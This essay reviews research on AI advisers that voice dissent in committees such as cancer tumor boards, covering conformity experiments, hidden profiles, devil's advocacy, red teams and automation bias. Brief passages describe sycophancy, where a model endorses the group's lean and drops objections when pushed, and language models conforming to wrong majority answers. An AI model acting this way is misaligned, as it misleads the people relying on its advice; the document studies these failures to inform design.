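# Designing AI advisers to voice dissent inside human committees

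## What committees, AI advisers and dissent are

A committee is a small group of people who must make a decision together, such as which treatment to offer a patient or whether to buy a company. An AI adviser is an AI system that contributes to the committee's discussion but leaves the decision to the human members. Most current advisers run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to read documents and write replies. Dissent is a stated disagreement with the position a group holds or is moving towards. A member who disagrees but stays silent has not dissented, so a committee can look unanimous even when several members have doubts.

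At the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, radiotherapists and pathologists meet as a tumor board to agree on a recommendation for each cancer patient. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, followed 17 of its cases. Before each meeting, they gave the patient's file to two small language models running on an ordinary laptop. The board saw the models' output only after it had discussed the case as usual and agreed on a plan. In one case, the board agreed on a plan without mentioning a secondary finding from a staging CT scan that nobody had yet checked. The output of one model, gemma-3-12b, pointed to the finding, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation.

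That is one case in 17, and the rest of the output was of mixed quality. Board members marked gemma-3-12b's text as potentially hazardous to the patient in 27% of their ratings. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, suggested a PET-CT scan (a costly whole-body scan) for 13 of the 17 patients, while the board wanted a new one for only one patient. Doctors who received 13 such suggestions would probably stop reading them, including any that mattered.

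A hospital that wanted to make such an adviser permanent would have to decide what it is for. It could build the adviser to help the board agree, by laying out the file, recalling the guidelines and steering the discussion towards a plan everyone can accept. This has some value, because boards have long lists and patients are waiting. *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions*, from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), lists fewer errors and "higher agreement between professionals" among the benefits of AI support. Or the hospital could build the adviser to raise what is missing from the discussion, such as the unchecked scan in Mainz, where the board already agreed and more agreement would not have helped the patient.

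### Why a committee agrees on the wrong thing

People conform, which means yielding to the group's view, for two reasons. The first is that the others may know better. A pathologist who hears four surgeons agree about an operation has some reason to doubt her own opinion of it, and yielding may be sensible. The second is to avoid the social consequences of standing out, such as prolonging the meeting, irritating the chair or getting a reputation for being difficult. An AI adviser does not face these consequences, which is a large part of its appeal as a dissenter.

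Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, recalls Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which found that people conformed despite obvious facts. Aldag also cites Richard Schanck, who wrote in the 1930s of "pluralistic ignorance", where each member who disagrees stays silent because they believe no one else disagrees.

The popular word for all this is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971 to describe the poor decisions that follow when a group's wish for agreement overrides its scrutiny of alternatives. His examples were disasters such as the Bay of Pigs landing, and he held that closely knit groups under stress were the ones at risk. The evidence for the full theory is thin. Aldag, a management scholar and long-standing critic of the theory, describes an experiment from 2000 that tested 23 of its predictions. Two held up, and seven came out significantly in the opposite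 direction. Other work he cites found less self-censorship and more dissent in cohesive groups, the opposite of what Janis expected. The word is still used as shorthand for agreeing too eagerly, but it doesn't show designers that the friendliest committee most needs a critic, or that every missed objection comes from fear. Buhr and colleagues attribute the risk of losing such a finding to hurry and the amount of information.

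### A small hidden profile

A committee can also make a bad decision when everyone is candid and nobody feels pressured. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by sharing facts that each of them alone knows.

In a simple example, three committee members are choosing between options A and B. All three know option B's three merits. Option A has six merits, but each member knows only two of them, with no overlap. Every merit counts equally, and there is nothing else to consider.

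| | Merits of A known | Merits of B known | Count, A to B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3 | 2 to 3 | B |
| Member 2 | a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | 2 to 3 | B |
| Member 3 | a5, a6 | b1, b2, b3 | 2 to 3 | B |
| All facts pooled | a1 to a6 | b1, b2, b3 | 6 to 3 | A |

Every member has reasoned correctly from what they know, and all of them vote for B. Giving more weight to the more confident members would not correct the decision. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* illustrates this with three people judging a suspect. Confidence weighting treats their votes as independent, although they rest on the same evidence.

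A little discussion would fix this. If Member 1 mentions both of her private facts, Members 2 and 3 each count four facts against three and switch to A. But groups tend not to share such facts. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), the study that launched this line of research, gave two reasons. A fact that more people know is more likely to come up, since any of them may mention it, and people mostly bring up facts that favor the option they already prefer.

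Some invented numbers show how strong the first effect is by itself. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. All three members know each merit of B, so the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and the chance that it comes up is about 66%. Only one member knows each merit of A, so its chance of coming up is 30%. On average, about two merits of B and 1.8 of A come up. Anyone judging by the conversation would think the options were nearly equal, although A has twice as many merits. The second effect then shifts the discussion further towards B.

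Stasser and Titus ran the experiment with psychology students, who met in groups of four to pick the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split the same information among the members, 18% did. When the split favored one particular rival, discussion raised support for him from 61% to 75%. Seven groups found the best candidate despite the split, and each happened to start with at least two members who favored him.

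Later work suggests that this result holds beyond one class of students. A meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports its finding that groups are eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts are split among members than when everyone has them all. Conflicting goals and indifference do not explain the failure. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave members the same preferences and paid them to choose well, but most groups still picked the inferior option.

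Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that three-person groups spent more of the discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. An adviser that expertly summarizes what everyone already knows may therefore add nothing.

The table also contains no minority view. A minority view is a position held by fewer members than the prevailing one (the term does not refer to demographic groups), and option A has no supporters before the discussion. An adviser designed to protect a lone doubter would have nobody to protect, so it would have to make the case for A itself or get the members to share what each of them alone knows.

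### When the adviser is one of the voices

Adding an AI to the meeting creates two new ways to agree too easily. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate independent checking. Buhr and colleagues argue that the Mainz board was protected from this because it agreed on a decision before seeing the model's answer, so it could not rely on that answer. They also concede that doctors may find it harder to change a decision once they have made it.

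Sycophancy is the opposite tendency, in which a model agrees with the people it talks to at the expense of accuracy. When the two combine, a committee's members can lean towards B, the adviser can pick up the lean and endorse B, and the members can then mistake the endorsement for an independent second opinion.

The opposite fault is objecting to everything, like the model with its PET-CT scans. Calibration is the standard for telling a measured objector from a noisy one. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, an adviser's dissent is calibrated if the committee turns out to be wrong in about 30% of the meetings where the adviser puts the chance of the committee being wrong at 30%.

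Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. If the unchecked scan was the Mainz board's only mistake in 17 cases, an adviser that attached "6% chance that you are wrong" to every case would have been almost perfectly calibrated. It would also have been useless, because the board needed to know which case to reopen.

### Four jobs for an adviser

"AI adviser" covers at least four jobs, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically carry over to another.

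The adviser may recommend an answer. HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers, reads a case summary, looks up guideline flowcharts or similar cases from a store of more than 2,000 past tumor board discussions, and writes a treatment recommendation with its reasons. The news site ASCO AI in Oncology (2026) reports, in *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies*, that HemaGuide matched the board's decision in 81.8% of 555 cases at a second hospital and in 82.8% of 64 cases in a silent trial, where a system runs alongside the clinic without influencing care. Matching the board is a reasonable first test of competence, but it is a poor test of a dissenter because a case in which the system is right and the board is wrong counts as a failure. About 100 of the 555 cases were mismatches, and the 81.8% figure does not show how many of those were the board's errors.

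The adviser can instead facilitate the discussion without recommending an answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 414 online volunteers a hidden-profile hiring task in groups of three. A facilitator running on OpenAI's GPT-5 summarized the chat, encouraged quiet members to contribute and, when a group agreed quickly, suggested considering an alternative. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. The share of groups in which all three members voted for the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

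That measure requires a unanimous vote, so part of the gain may come from groups agreeing more often, which they did. But the groups that shared one public facilitator also brought out more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 for groups without help. So helping a group agree doesn't always conflict with bringing out missing information. These results may not carry over to a tumor board, though, because the participants were strangers in a text chat working on a puzzle with a known answer.

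A third possibility is for the adviser to act as a devil's advocate, a person or AI assigned to argue against the prevailing position whatever they believe. Or the adviser may state its own disagreement, speaking against the committee only when it reaches a different conclusion about the case. The human counterpart of this is authentic dissent, which comes from someone who believes the position they argue.

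An assigned objection and an adviser's own objection can be worded identically, but a committee can infer different things from them. Suppose a committee gets 10 of every 100 decisions wrong. A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so after an objection the chance that the decision is wrong is still 10%. The arguments may be good, but members have to judge them entirely on their merits. Now suppose an adviser speaks only when it disagrees, and objects to 6 of the 10 wrong decisions and 9 of the 90 right ones. Of its 15 objections, 6 are correct, so a decision it objects to has a 40% chance of being wrong, even before anyone weighs the argument.

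The AI adviser's silence is also informative, unlike that of a devil's advocate who missed the meeting. Of the 85 decisions the adviser does not object to, 4 are wrong, a little under 5%. Members may come to treat its silence as approval, which is another way automation bias can arise.

Conviction also matters, at least among people. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate struggled to argue points they did not believe, and raised superficial or less persuasive objections. Experiments have directly compared assigned and sincere dissent among people. A committee can test an AI adviser without settling whether a language model believes anything. It can change the case file so that the evidence supports the committee, then check whether the adviser still objects. If it does, it is playing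 devil's advocate, however it is labelled.

By this test, the devil's advocate messages in the hiring experiment were assigned. The facilitator could detect that a group was agreeing fast, but not whether the group was wrong. The researchers had asked the Mainz models for recommendations instead of dissent, and the useful objection was a by-product of one recommendation.

### Where such advisers stand in late 2026

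Most AI advisers in use handle paperwork. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a panel of American cancer-care executives and clinicians thought AI should assist doctors, not replace them. One panelist saw the clearest gains so far in assembling information, such as pulling the key detail out of hundreds of pages of hospital notes. This is a more modest task than dissent, but it is also how an adviser comes to notice an unchecked scan.

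An executive interviewed in *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) says that company boards likewise use AI mainly to summarize papers and tidy minutes. At one company that makes frequent acquisitions, though, a director asks the AI to argue against every deal, so the people around the table don't have to play devil's advocate. This story comes from the head of a firm that sells board software, and he offers no evidence that the deals got better. Pippa Begg, who runs another such firm, expects that an AI could eventually sit in on meetings and interrupt to say "I disagree", but she called giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

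## What human devil's advocates, red teams and genuine dissenters achieve

Psychologists were testing how a single dissenter affects a group decades before AI could take part in meetings. The best-known experiments used a task so easy that people should have answered correctly without a dissenter.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which groups of seven to nine male college students compared the lengths of lines. Each student in turn said aloud which of three lines on one card matched the single line on another. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The one real subject, who spoke near the end, had to go along or contradict everyone. People make mistakes less than 1% of the time when they do this task alone, but Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

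Subjects gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person gave the right answer, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. The drop was even steeper in Asch's first report, from 1951, where errors fell from about 32% to 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a study of conformity in language models.

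Even a wrong objection can free people to say what they think. In one of Asch's line-judging experiments, a helper contradicted the majority with an answer even further from the truth than theirs. Participants' errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner. But the participants could see the lines for themselves, so the helper's answer was unlikely to mislead them, whereas a wrong objection about a patient or a contract might mislead a committee.

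The ally also helped less once he stopped dissenting. In one version, a partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 subjects never yielded during those rounds. When he then joined the majority, the subjects' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

This kind of conformity is real, but its strength varies between studies. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people on a Swiss campus and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25%. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* mentions a British replication from 1980 that found almost no conformity. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing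 Pessimism*, complains that textbooks emphasize conformity although about 68% of the answers given under pressure were independent.

### When nobody has the right answer

Asch's subjects could see the right answer and needed only the courage to say it, which an ally could give them. An ally may not help in a hidden profile, where no member can see the best option because the facts that favor it are scattered among them.

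In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether dissent improves group decisions. Students in groups of three acted as a committee hiring an airline pilot. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each member's sheet listed three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. The researchers asked the students privately whom they preferred, then formed groups based on the answers.

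| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all preferred wrong candidates | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

In the third row, 12 groups chose the best candidate even though none of their members had preferred that candidate at the start. Their disagreement kept them talking. Groups with any dissent talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups without it, and brought out 71% of the facts instead of 54%. In one group that began in agreement, members only stated their preferences and mentioned no facts at all. The researchers' statistical analysis traced the better decisions to how much a group talked about the best candidate. Groups with three different opinions did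 no better than groups with one member against two.

The effect in the third row is less certain than the one in the fourth. The difference between 2 of 28 groups and 12 of 46 hiring the right pilot is only just statistically significant, and the other 34 of those 46 groups still hired the wrong one. In an earlier experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985) expected groups split between two wrong candidates to do better than groups united behind one, but the split groups did slightly worse (12% against 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the intended split rarely happened, because by one count at most 15 of 57 groups held the preferences that the experimenters had tried to give them.

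### Objecting on assignment

When a committee's members all agree, organizations appoint someone to dissent. The Catholic Church created the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and dropped the traditional post in 1983. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to make the case against her. Hitchens believed his argument, but the Church heard it and judged it irrelevant.

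Nemeth had long doubted that an appointed critic could do what a sincere one does, and she ran two experiments to test this. In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation. Everyone favored a low sum, as Nemeth expected from earlier tests. The messages each participant read were scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum as their own opinion. In others, that member made the same arguments, but the participants knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

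Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons to support their original view. Psychologists call this bolstering, and a devil's advocate is supposed to have the opposite effect.

One possible explanation was that people assumed the advocate did not mean it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate privately agreed with the majority and that another believed what she was arguing, but it did not know the third's opinion. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with scripted arguments, and each participant then proposed as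 many solutions as possible. Only authentic dissent led to more and better solutions. The three advocates did equally poorly, including the one whom everyone knew to be sincere, so being asked to object was enough to cancel the benefit.

Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can change the mind of a person who is playing a part, so the others don't engage with that person as they would with a real opponent. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. They measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached a correct decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better, and that reading a dissenting opinion on one's own may differ from arguing about it in a group.

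*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, comes closer to a working committee. It put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others contained a real minority view, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether groups mainly sought information that supported the option they already favored. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly through its effect on members' confidence.

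### Why business schools still teach it

Management researchers have a better opinion of the devil's advocate. Their experiments usually compare it with consensus, where members discuss a plan until they agree, and with dialectical inquiry, where someone presents a full counter-plan and the group debates both. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested all three with middle managers who were advancing in their careers. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better decisions than consensus, and neither beat the other. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offer a reason in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. Groups using either method produced better recommendations than their average member would have alone, while consensus groups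 did not.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the research also found, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not.

Whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better seems to depend on the experiment. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and made better choices than groups using dialectical inquiry. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, found that dialectical inquiry left the simulated firms better placed for the long term. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a planning task. Those with a devil's advocate produced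 better assumptions but took longer.

These results conflict with Nemeth's less than they seem to. Nemeth compared an assigned objector with a sincere one, while the management researchers mostly compared an assigned objector with none. An assigned critique can be worse than a sincere one and still better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also suspect that part of the gain comes from giving the discussion a structure, rather than from dissent itself.

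In much of the management research, the devil's advocate was a written report rather than a person, a difference that matters for anyone building an AI adviser. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) followed earlier experiments in presenting objections as consulting reports, and compared a sober critique with an emotional, "carping" one. People who read the sober version made better decisions. Face-to-face groups given the carping version considered the fewest alternatives, reached the poorest solutions and agreed in the fewest rounds of voting. Irritation at the critique seems to have hurried them into agreement.

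Assigned and real dissent may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three make a series of decisions about allocating money. The tendency to keep backing a losing choice was weaker in groups that had a devil's advocate and whose members had also started with different preferences. Perhaps the role gives an existing doubter permission to keep objecting, which would make it a poor substitute for a real doubter.

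In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on hidden-profile tasks than groups that talked freely. They warn that the benefit may shrink when the facts are harder to piece together.

### What is left of groupthink

Irving Janis built his theory of groupthink on historical cases he chose because they were disasters. If nine in ten cabinets played down their members' doubts and this did no harm, about nine in ten policy disasters would still come from such cabinets, as would about nine in ten successes. Janis did compare his failures with a few successes, such as the American handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew how each case ended before he judged the quality of the discussion.

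Later researchers tried to be more systematic. Klocke (2007) describes an analysis of historical cases in which top management teams that were more open to outside information made better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are wary of this kind of evidence because it relies on ratings made in hindsight. People who believe that open debate leads to good decisions may remember more debate, or see more of it in the record, when a decision turned out well.

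The failed laboratory tests that Aldag collected mostly count against Janis's account of what causes groupthink. A narrower claim has held up better, namely that a group whose members already agree examines too little before it decides. The pilot experiment shows this in groups of near strangers who were under no particular stress and had no overbearing leader. An adviser could therefore watch for agreement that forms before the group has considered the facts.

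### Red teams and the tenth man

Armies and intelligence services have tried to make dissent a permanent job. A red team is a separate group assigned to attack a plan or conclusion before the organization adopts it. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which the red side played the Soviet Union. A devil's advocate is usually a committee member who speaks for a few minutes, whereas a red team has its own staff and time to prepare. Ideally, it reports to someone above the people whose plan it attacks. Nemeth mentions in Spirituality & Health that Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, who have written on group decisions, recommend red teams as a stronger kind of devil's advocate. She objects again that the critics are playing a role.

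That objection is weaker against some red teams than others. If a red team hired to break into a computer network gets in, the break-in shows that the network is vulnerable, whether or not the team was sincere. A red team that disputes a forecast about a foreign government has only arguments to offer, and the forecasters can dismiss these as the arguments it was paid to make.

Israel's version belongs to this second kind. The Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973 surprised Israeli military intelligence, whose analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. The service afterwards set up a small unit, known by an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "on the contrary", to argue against the service's own assessments. Popular accounts turned this into the "tenth man" rule that if nine people agree, the tenth has to disagree and work out what follows if the nine are wrong. The rule owes much of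 its fame to the zombie story *World War Z*, and it simplifies the real practice, in which a standing office reviews assessments and writes opposing papers.

It is hard to say how well any of this works. The case for red teams rests largely on anecdotes and case histories, because nobody can run the same war with and without the critics, and a disaster that a red team prevented does not appear in the record. Israel still had its dissent unit when Hamas attacked by surprise in October 2023. That failure shows that an organization can keep such a unit for fifty years and still miss the kind of attack it was meant to catch, though one failure does not prove the unit useless.

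The experiments suggest how such a practice turns into ritual. The planners learn to sit through an objection that comes every time, and if Nemeth is right about bolstering, they become more confident in their plans. They can also record that they heard the other side. A leader who suspects this could count how many plans changed after an objection in the past year.

Devil's advocacy may work better when the advocate puts more effort into it. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Schlitz), Nemeth praises an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After the firm has decided to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. Her endorsement is slightly surprising because the memo is still an assignment,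 and she offers no figures on whether the firm's investments did better as a result. The memo may differ from ordinary devil's advocacy because someone who spends several days making a case sometimes comes to believe it.

### What dissent costs

The most obvious drawback of dissent is that it slows groups down. In the pilot experiment, groups with dissent talked 70% longer than the others. The extra time is trivial for a single large acquisition, but it matters a lot for a committee with dozens of cases to get through in an afternoon.

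Members may also like the result less. In the experiment by Schweiger and colleagues, the managers who had argued made better decisions than the consensus groups but accepted them less readily. Waddell and colleagues found more personal friction in the groups with a devil's advocate and worried that it would make the decision harder to carry out. But with practice, Schweiger's managers reached decisions faster and reacted better to the process. *The Boundaries Extended* even found its participants more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, contrary to earlier studies. Still, a committee that judges its adviser by a satisfaction survey could easily get rid of one that was improving its decisions.

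Dissent can also hurt the dissenter's standing in the group. In 1951, the psychologist Stanley Schachter planted three actors in discussion groups of men. One always agreed with the majority, one disagreed at first and then changed his mind, and one disagreed throughout. The members directed more and more of their talk at the holdout, and the more cohesive groups eventually rejected him. This seems to conflict with the work Aldag cites, in which cohesive groups showed more dissent. Perhaps members of a cohesive group feel free to disagree for a while but are rejected if they persist.

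### What a machine could take over

An AI adviser could play the part of Schachter's holdout with little harm to anyone. It could also do much of what helped in the pilot experiment, where groups gained from discussing a neglected candidate more and having more facts available. The source of those facts doesn't need to believe anything. The consulting reports are also encouraging, because written documents have no convictions either. They also suggest that the adviser should keep its tone sober.

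Asch's ally is harder to replace with software, because he was another student who ran the same risk of looking foolish, and the subjects spoke of feeling warmth and closeness towards him. A lone doubter on a committee may or may not feel less alone because software agrees with her. If she does, the experiment with the deserting partner suggests that a sycophantic adviser that backs her objection and then drops it when the chair pushes back could leave her as exposed as if it had never spoken. Going by Asch's results, stating the objection once and then keeping quiet would do less damage.

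A human dissenter may not help an AI adviser resist a majority either. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 openly available language models questions along with wrong answers from seven other participants. When the models were told that these participants belonged to their own group, they adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time. Adding one ally from the same group who gave the correct answer barely changed this rate (16.4%). Instructing the models to reason before answering helped more, reducing conformity to a majority with no group label from 13.3% to 6.7%. A designer should therefore not assume that one doubtful surgeon will help an AI adviser resist the majority as she might help a colleague.

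Sincerity is the hardest part of human dissent to reproduce in an AI adviser. If people engage with a real dissenter because they might change her mind, an adviser can offer something similar by withdrawing its objection only when a member supplies the missing fact. But it has no equivalent of courage. When a junior doctor contradicts the head of surgery, her colleagues can infer that she is fairly sure, because she has something to lose if she is wrong. An adviser has nothing to lose, so the committee needs some other reason to take its objection seriously, such as a record of how often its earlier objections turned out to be right.

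Another possibility is to relay a doubt that a member sincerely holds. *Conviction by Proxy*, from the newsletter Before the Meeting, argues that when a facilitator reads out an anonymous doubt, the group hears a real disagreement because somebody in the room meant it. An AI could do the same by rewording a member's view and posting it without a name, which is called relayed dissent. The newsletter's writer admits that the argument assumes bolstering comes from perceived insincerity.

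Nemeth's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that committees will hear an AI adviser's objections as genuine dissent. Everyone knew that one of the devil's advocates believed what she was saying, but her arguments still did no good, because the experimenter had asked her to make them. AI advisers also do what someone has asked them to do, so even one that objects only when its own assessment differs from the committee's may sound like an advocate doing its job. Experiments with human dissenters cannot settle whether people hear it that way, but groups have since worked with AI devil's advocates, and designers can vary how an objection is labelled.

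## How AI advice sways individuals and groups

An AI adviser's objection is a kind of advice, because it tells a committee that its plan is probably wrong. A committee that follows wrong recommendations may follow wrong objections just as readily and give up a good plan. Designers should therefore find out how strongly an adviser sways people before they instruct it to object.

Most experiments on this question have tested AI recommendations rather than objections. In several, though, participants committed to an answer before seeing an AI answer that contradicted it, much like a committee whose adviser objects.

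Automation bias predates language models, and researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

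### Planted errors and trained physicians

Training in AI doesn't remove the effect either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

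Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. This is an average over six cases, only three of which included errors in the AI's advice, so the loss on those three was probably closer to 28 points.

The trial can't show that AI misleads doctors more than other sources of false information do. Both groups got their advice from ChatGPT, and no group got the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. A hospital that installs an AI adviser has to deal with the consequences of its errors either way, but the remedy depends on why the advice misled doctors. If it misled them because it was false but plausible, reminding them that it came from a machine may not help much.

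People can also make the same mistake as an AI without having followed it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the researchers recorded the AI's suggestions even when physicians could not see them. When the AI was wrong, physicians made a matching error in 57% of consultations if they saw its suggestion and in 40% if they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some cases are misleading in themselves, and a study without a group that could not see the suggestions would have attributed all the matching errors to physicians following the AI.

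Qazi's group registered a second trial, planned for about 50 physicians, to test whether warnings help. The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again describes six cases with errors in half of the recommendations. One group of physicians sees the recommendations in plain text. The other also sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colored signal based on three models' average confidence in the recommendation. The signal is red if that average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

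Such a signal could make physicians more suspicious of wrong advice, or more suspicious of all advice. Either would raise scores in a trial where half of the advice is wrong. But in a clinic where 90% of the advice is right, suspicion of all advice would do harm.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants agreed with the AI more often with the richest interface than with the plainest, but were no better at spotting its mistakes. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

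### Two reliance rates

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer that CORA had generated with the Llama-4 Scout model, judged whether its sources supported it, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

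The first number, relative AI reliance or the adoption rate, is how often physicians switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second, relative self-reliance or the resistance rate, is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Chanda's physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%).

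Physicians were more likely to follow CORA's advice, right or wrong, when they thought that at least one source supported its answer. They adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time in those cases, compared with 34% when they thought no source did, but they resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time, compared with 92%. Trusting the citations was reasonable on the whole. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most raters thought a source supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The risk came from sources that covered the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer.

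The resistance figures come from only 23 decisions with apparent support and 25 without. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Chanda and colleagues concede that part of the overall gain may come from reconsidering the answers, since no group did so without CORA.

The rates still illustrate how persuasive objections could affect a committee. The invented adviser from earlier objects to 6 of a committee's 10 wrong decisions and 9 of its 90 right ones. We assume that members respond to its objections as these physicians responded to CORA, and that accepting a correct objection fixes the decision.

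| Rates taken from decisions where | Errors fixed | Good decisions lost | Net change per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation seemed to support the AI | 2.0 | 0.7 | +1.3 |
| All decisions together | 3.9 | 3.2 | +0.7 |
| A citation seemed to support the AI | 4.6 | 5.9 | −1.3 |

The most persuasive adviser makes the committee worse, because more of its objections are wrong than right. The estimate in the last row is somewhat too pessimistic, since the adviser would less often find a source that seems to support a wrong objection.

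This committee gains only if it accepts right objections more than 1.5 times as often as wrong ones, because it hears 9 wrong objections for every 6 right ones. The ratio would have to be much higher if a devil's advocate challenged all 100 decisions. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, show that revising yes-or-no decisions helps only when people reverse wrong decisions more than a/(1 − a) times as often as right ones, where a is the share of decisions that were right at first. At 90% accuracy, that is nine times. They tested five language models, and none met this condition when the disagreement supposedly came from an expert, with accuracy falling by up to 16.1 points.

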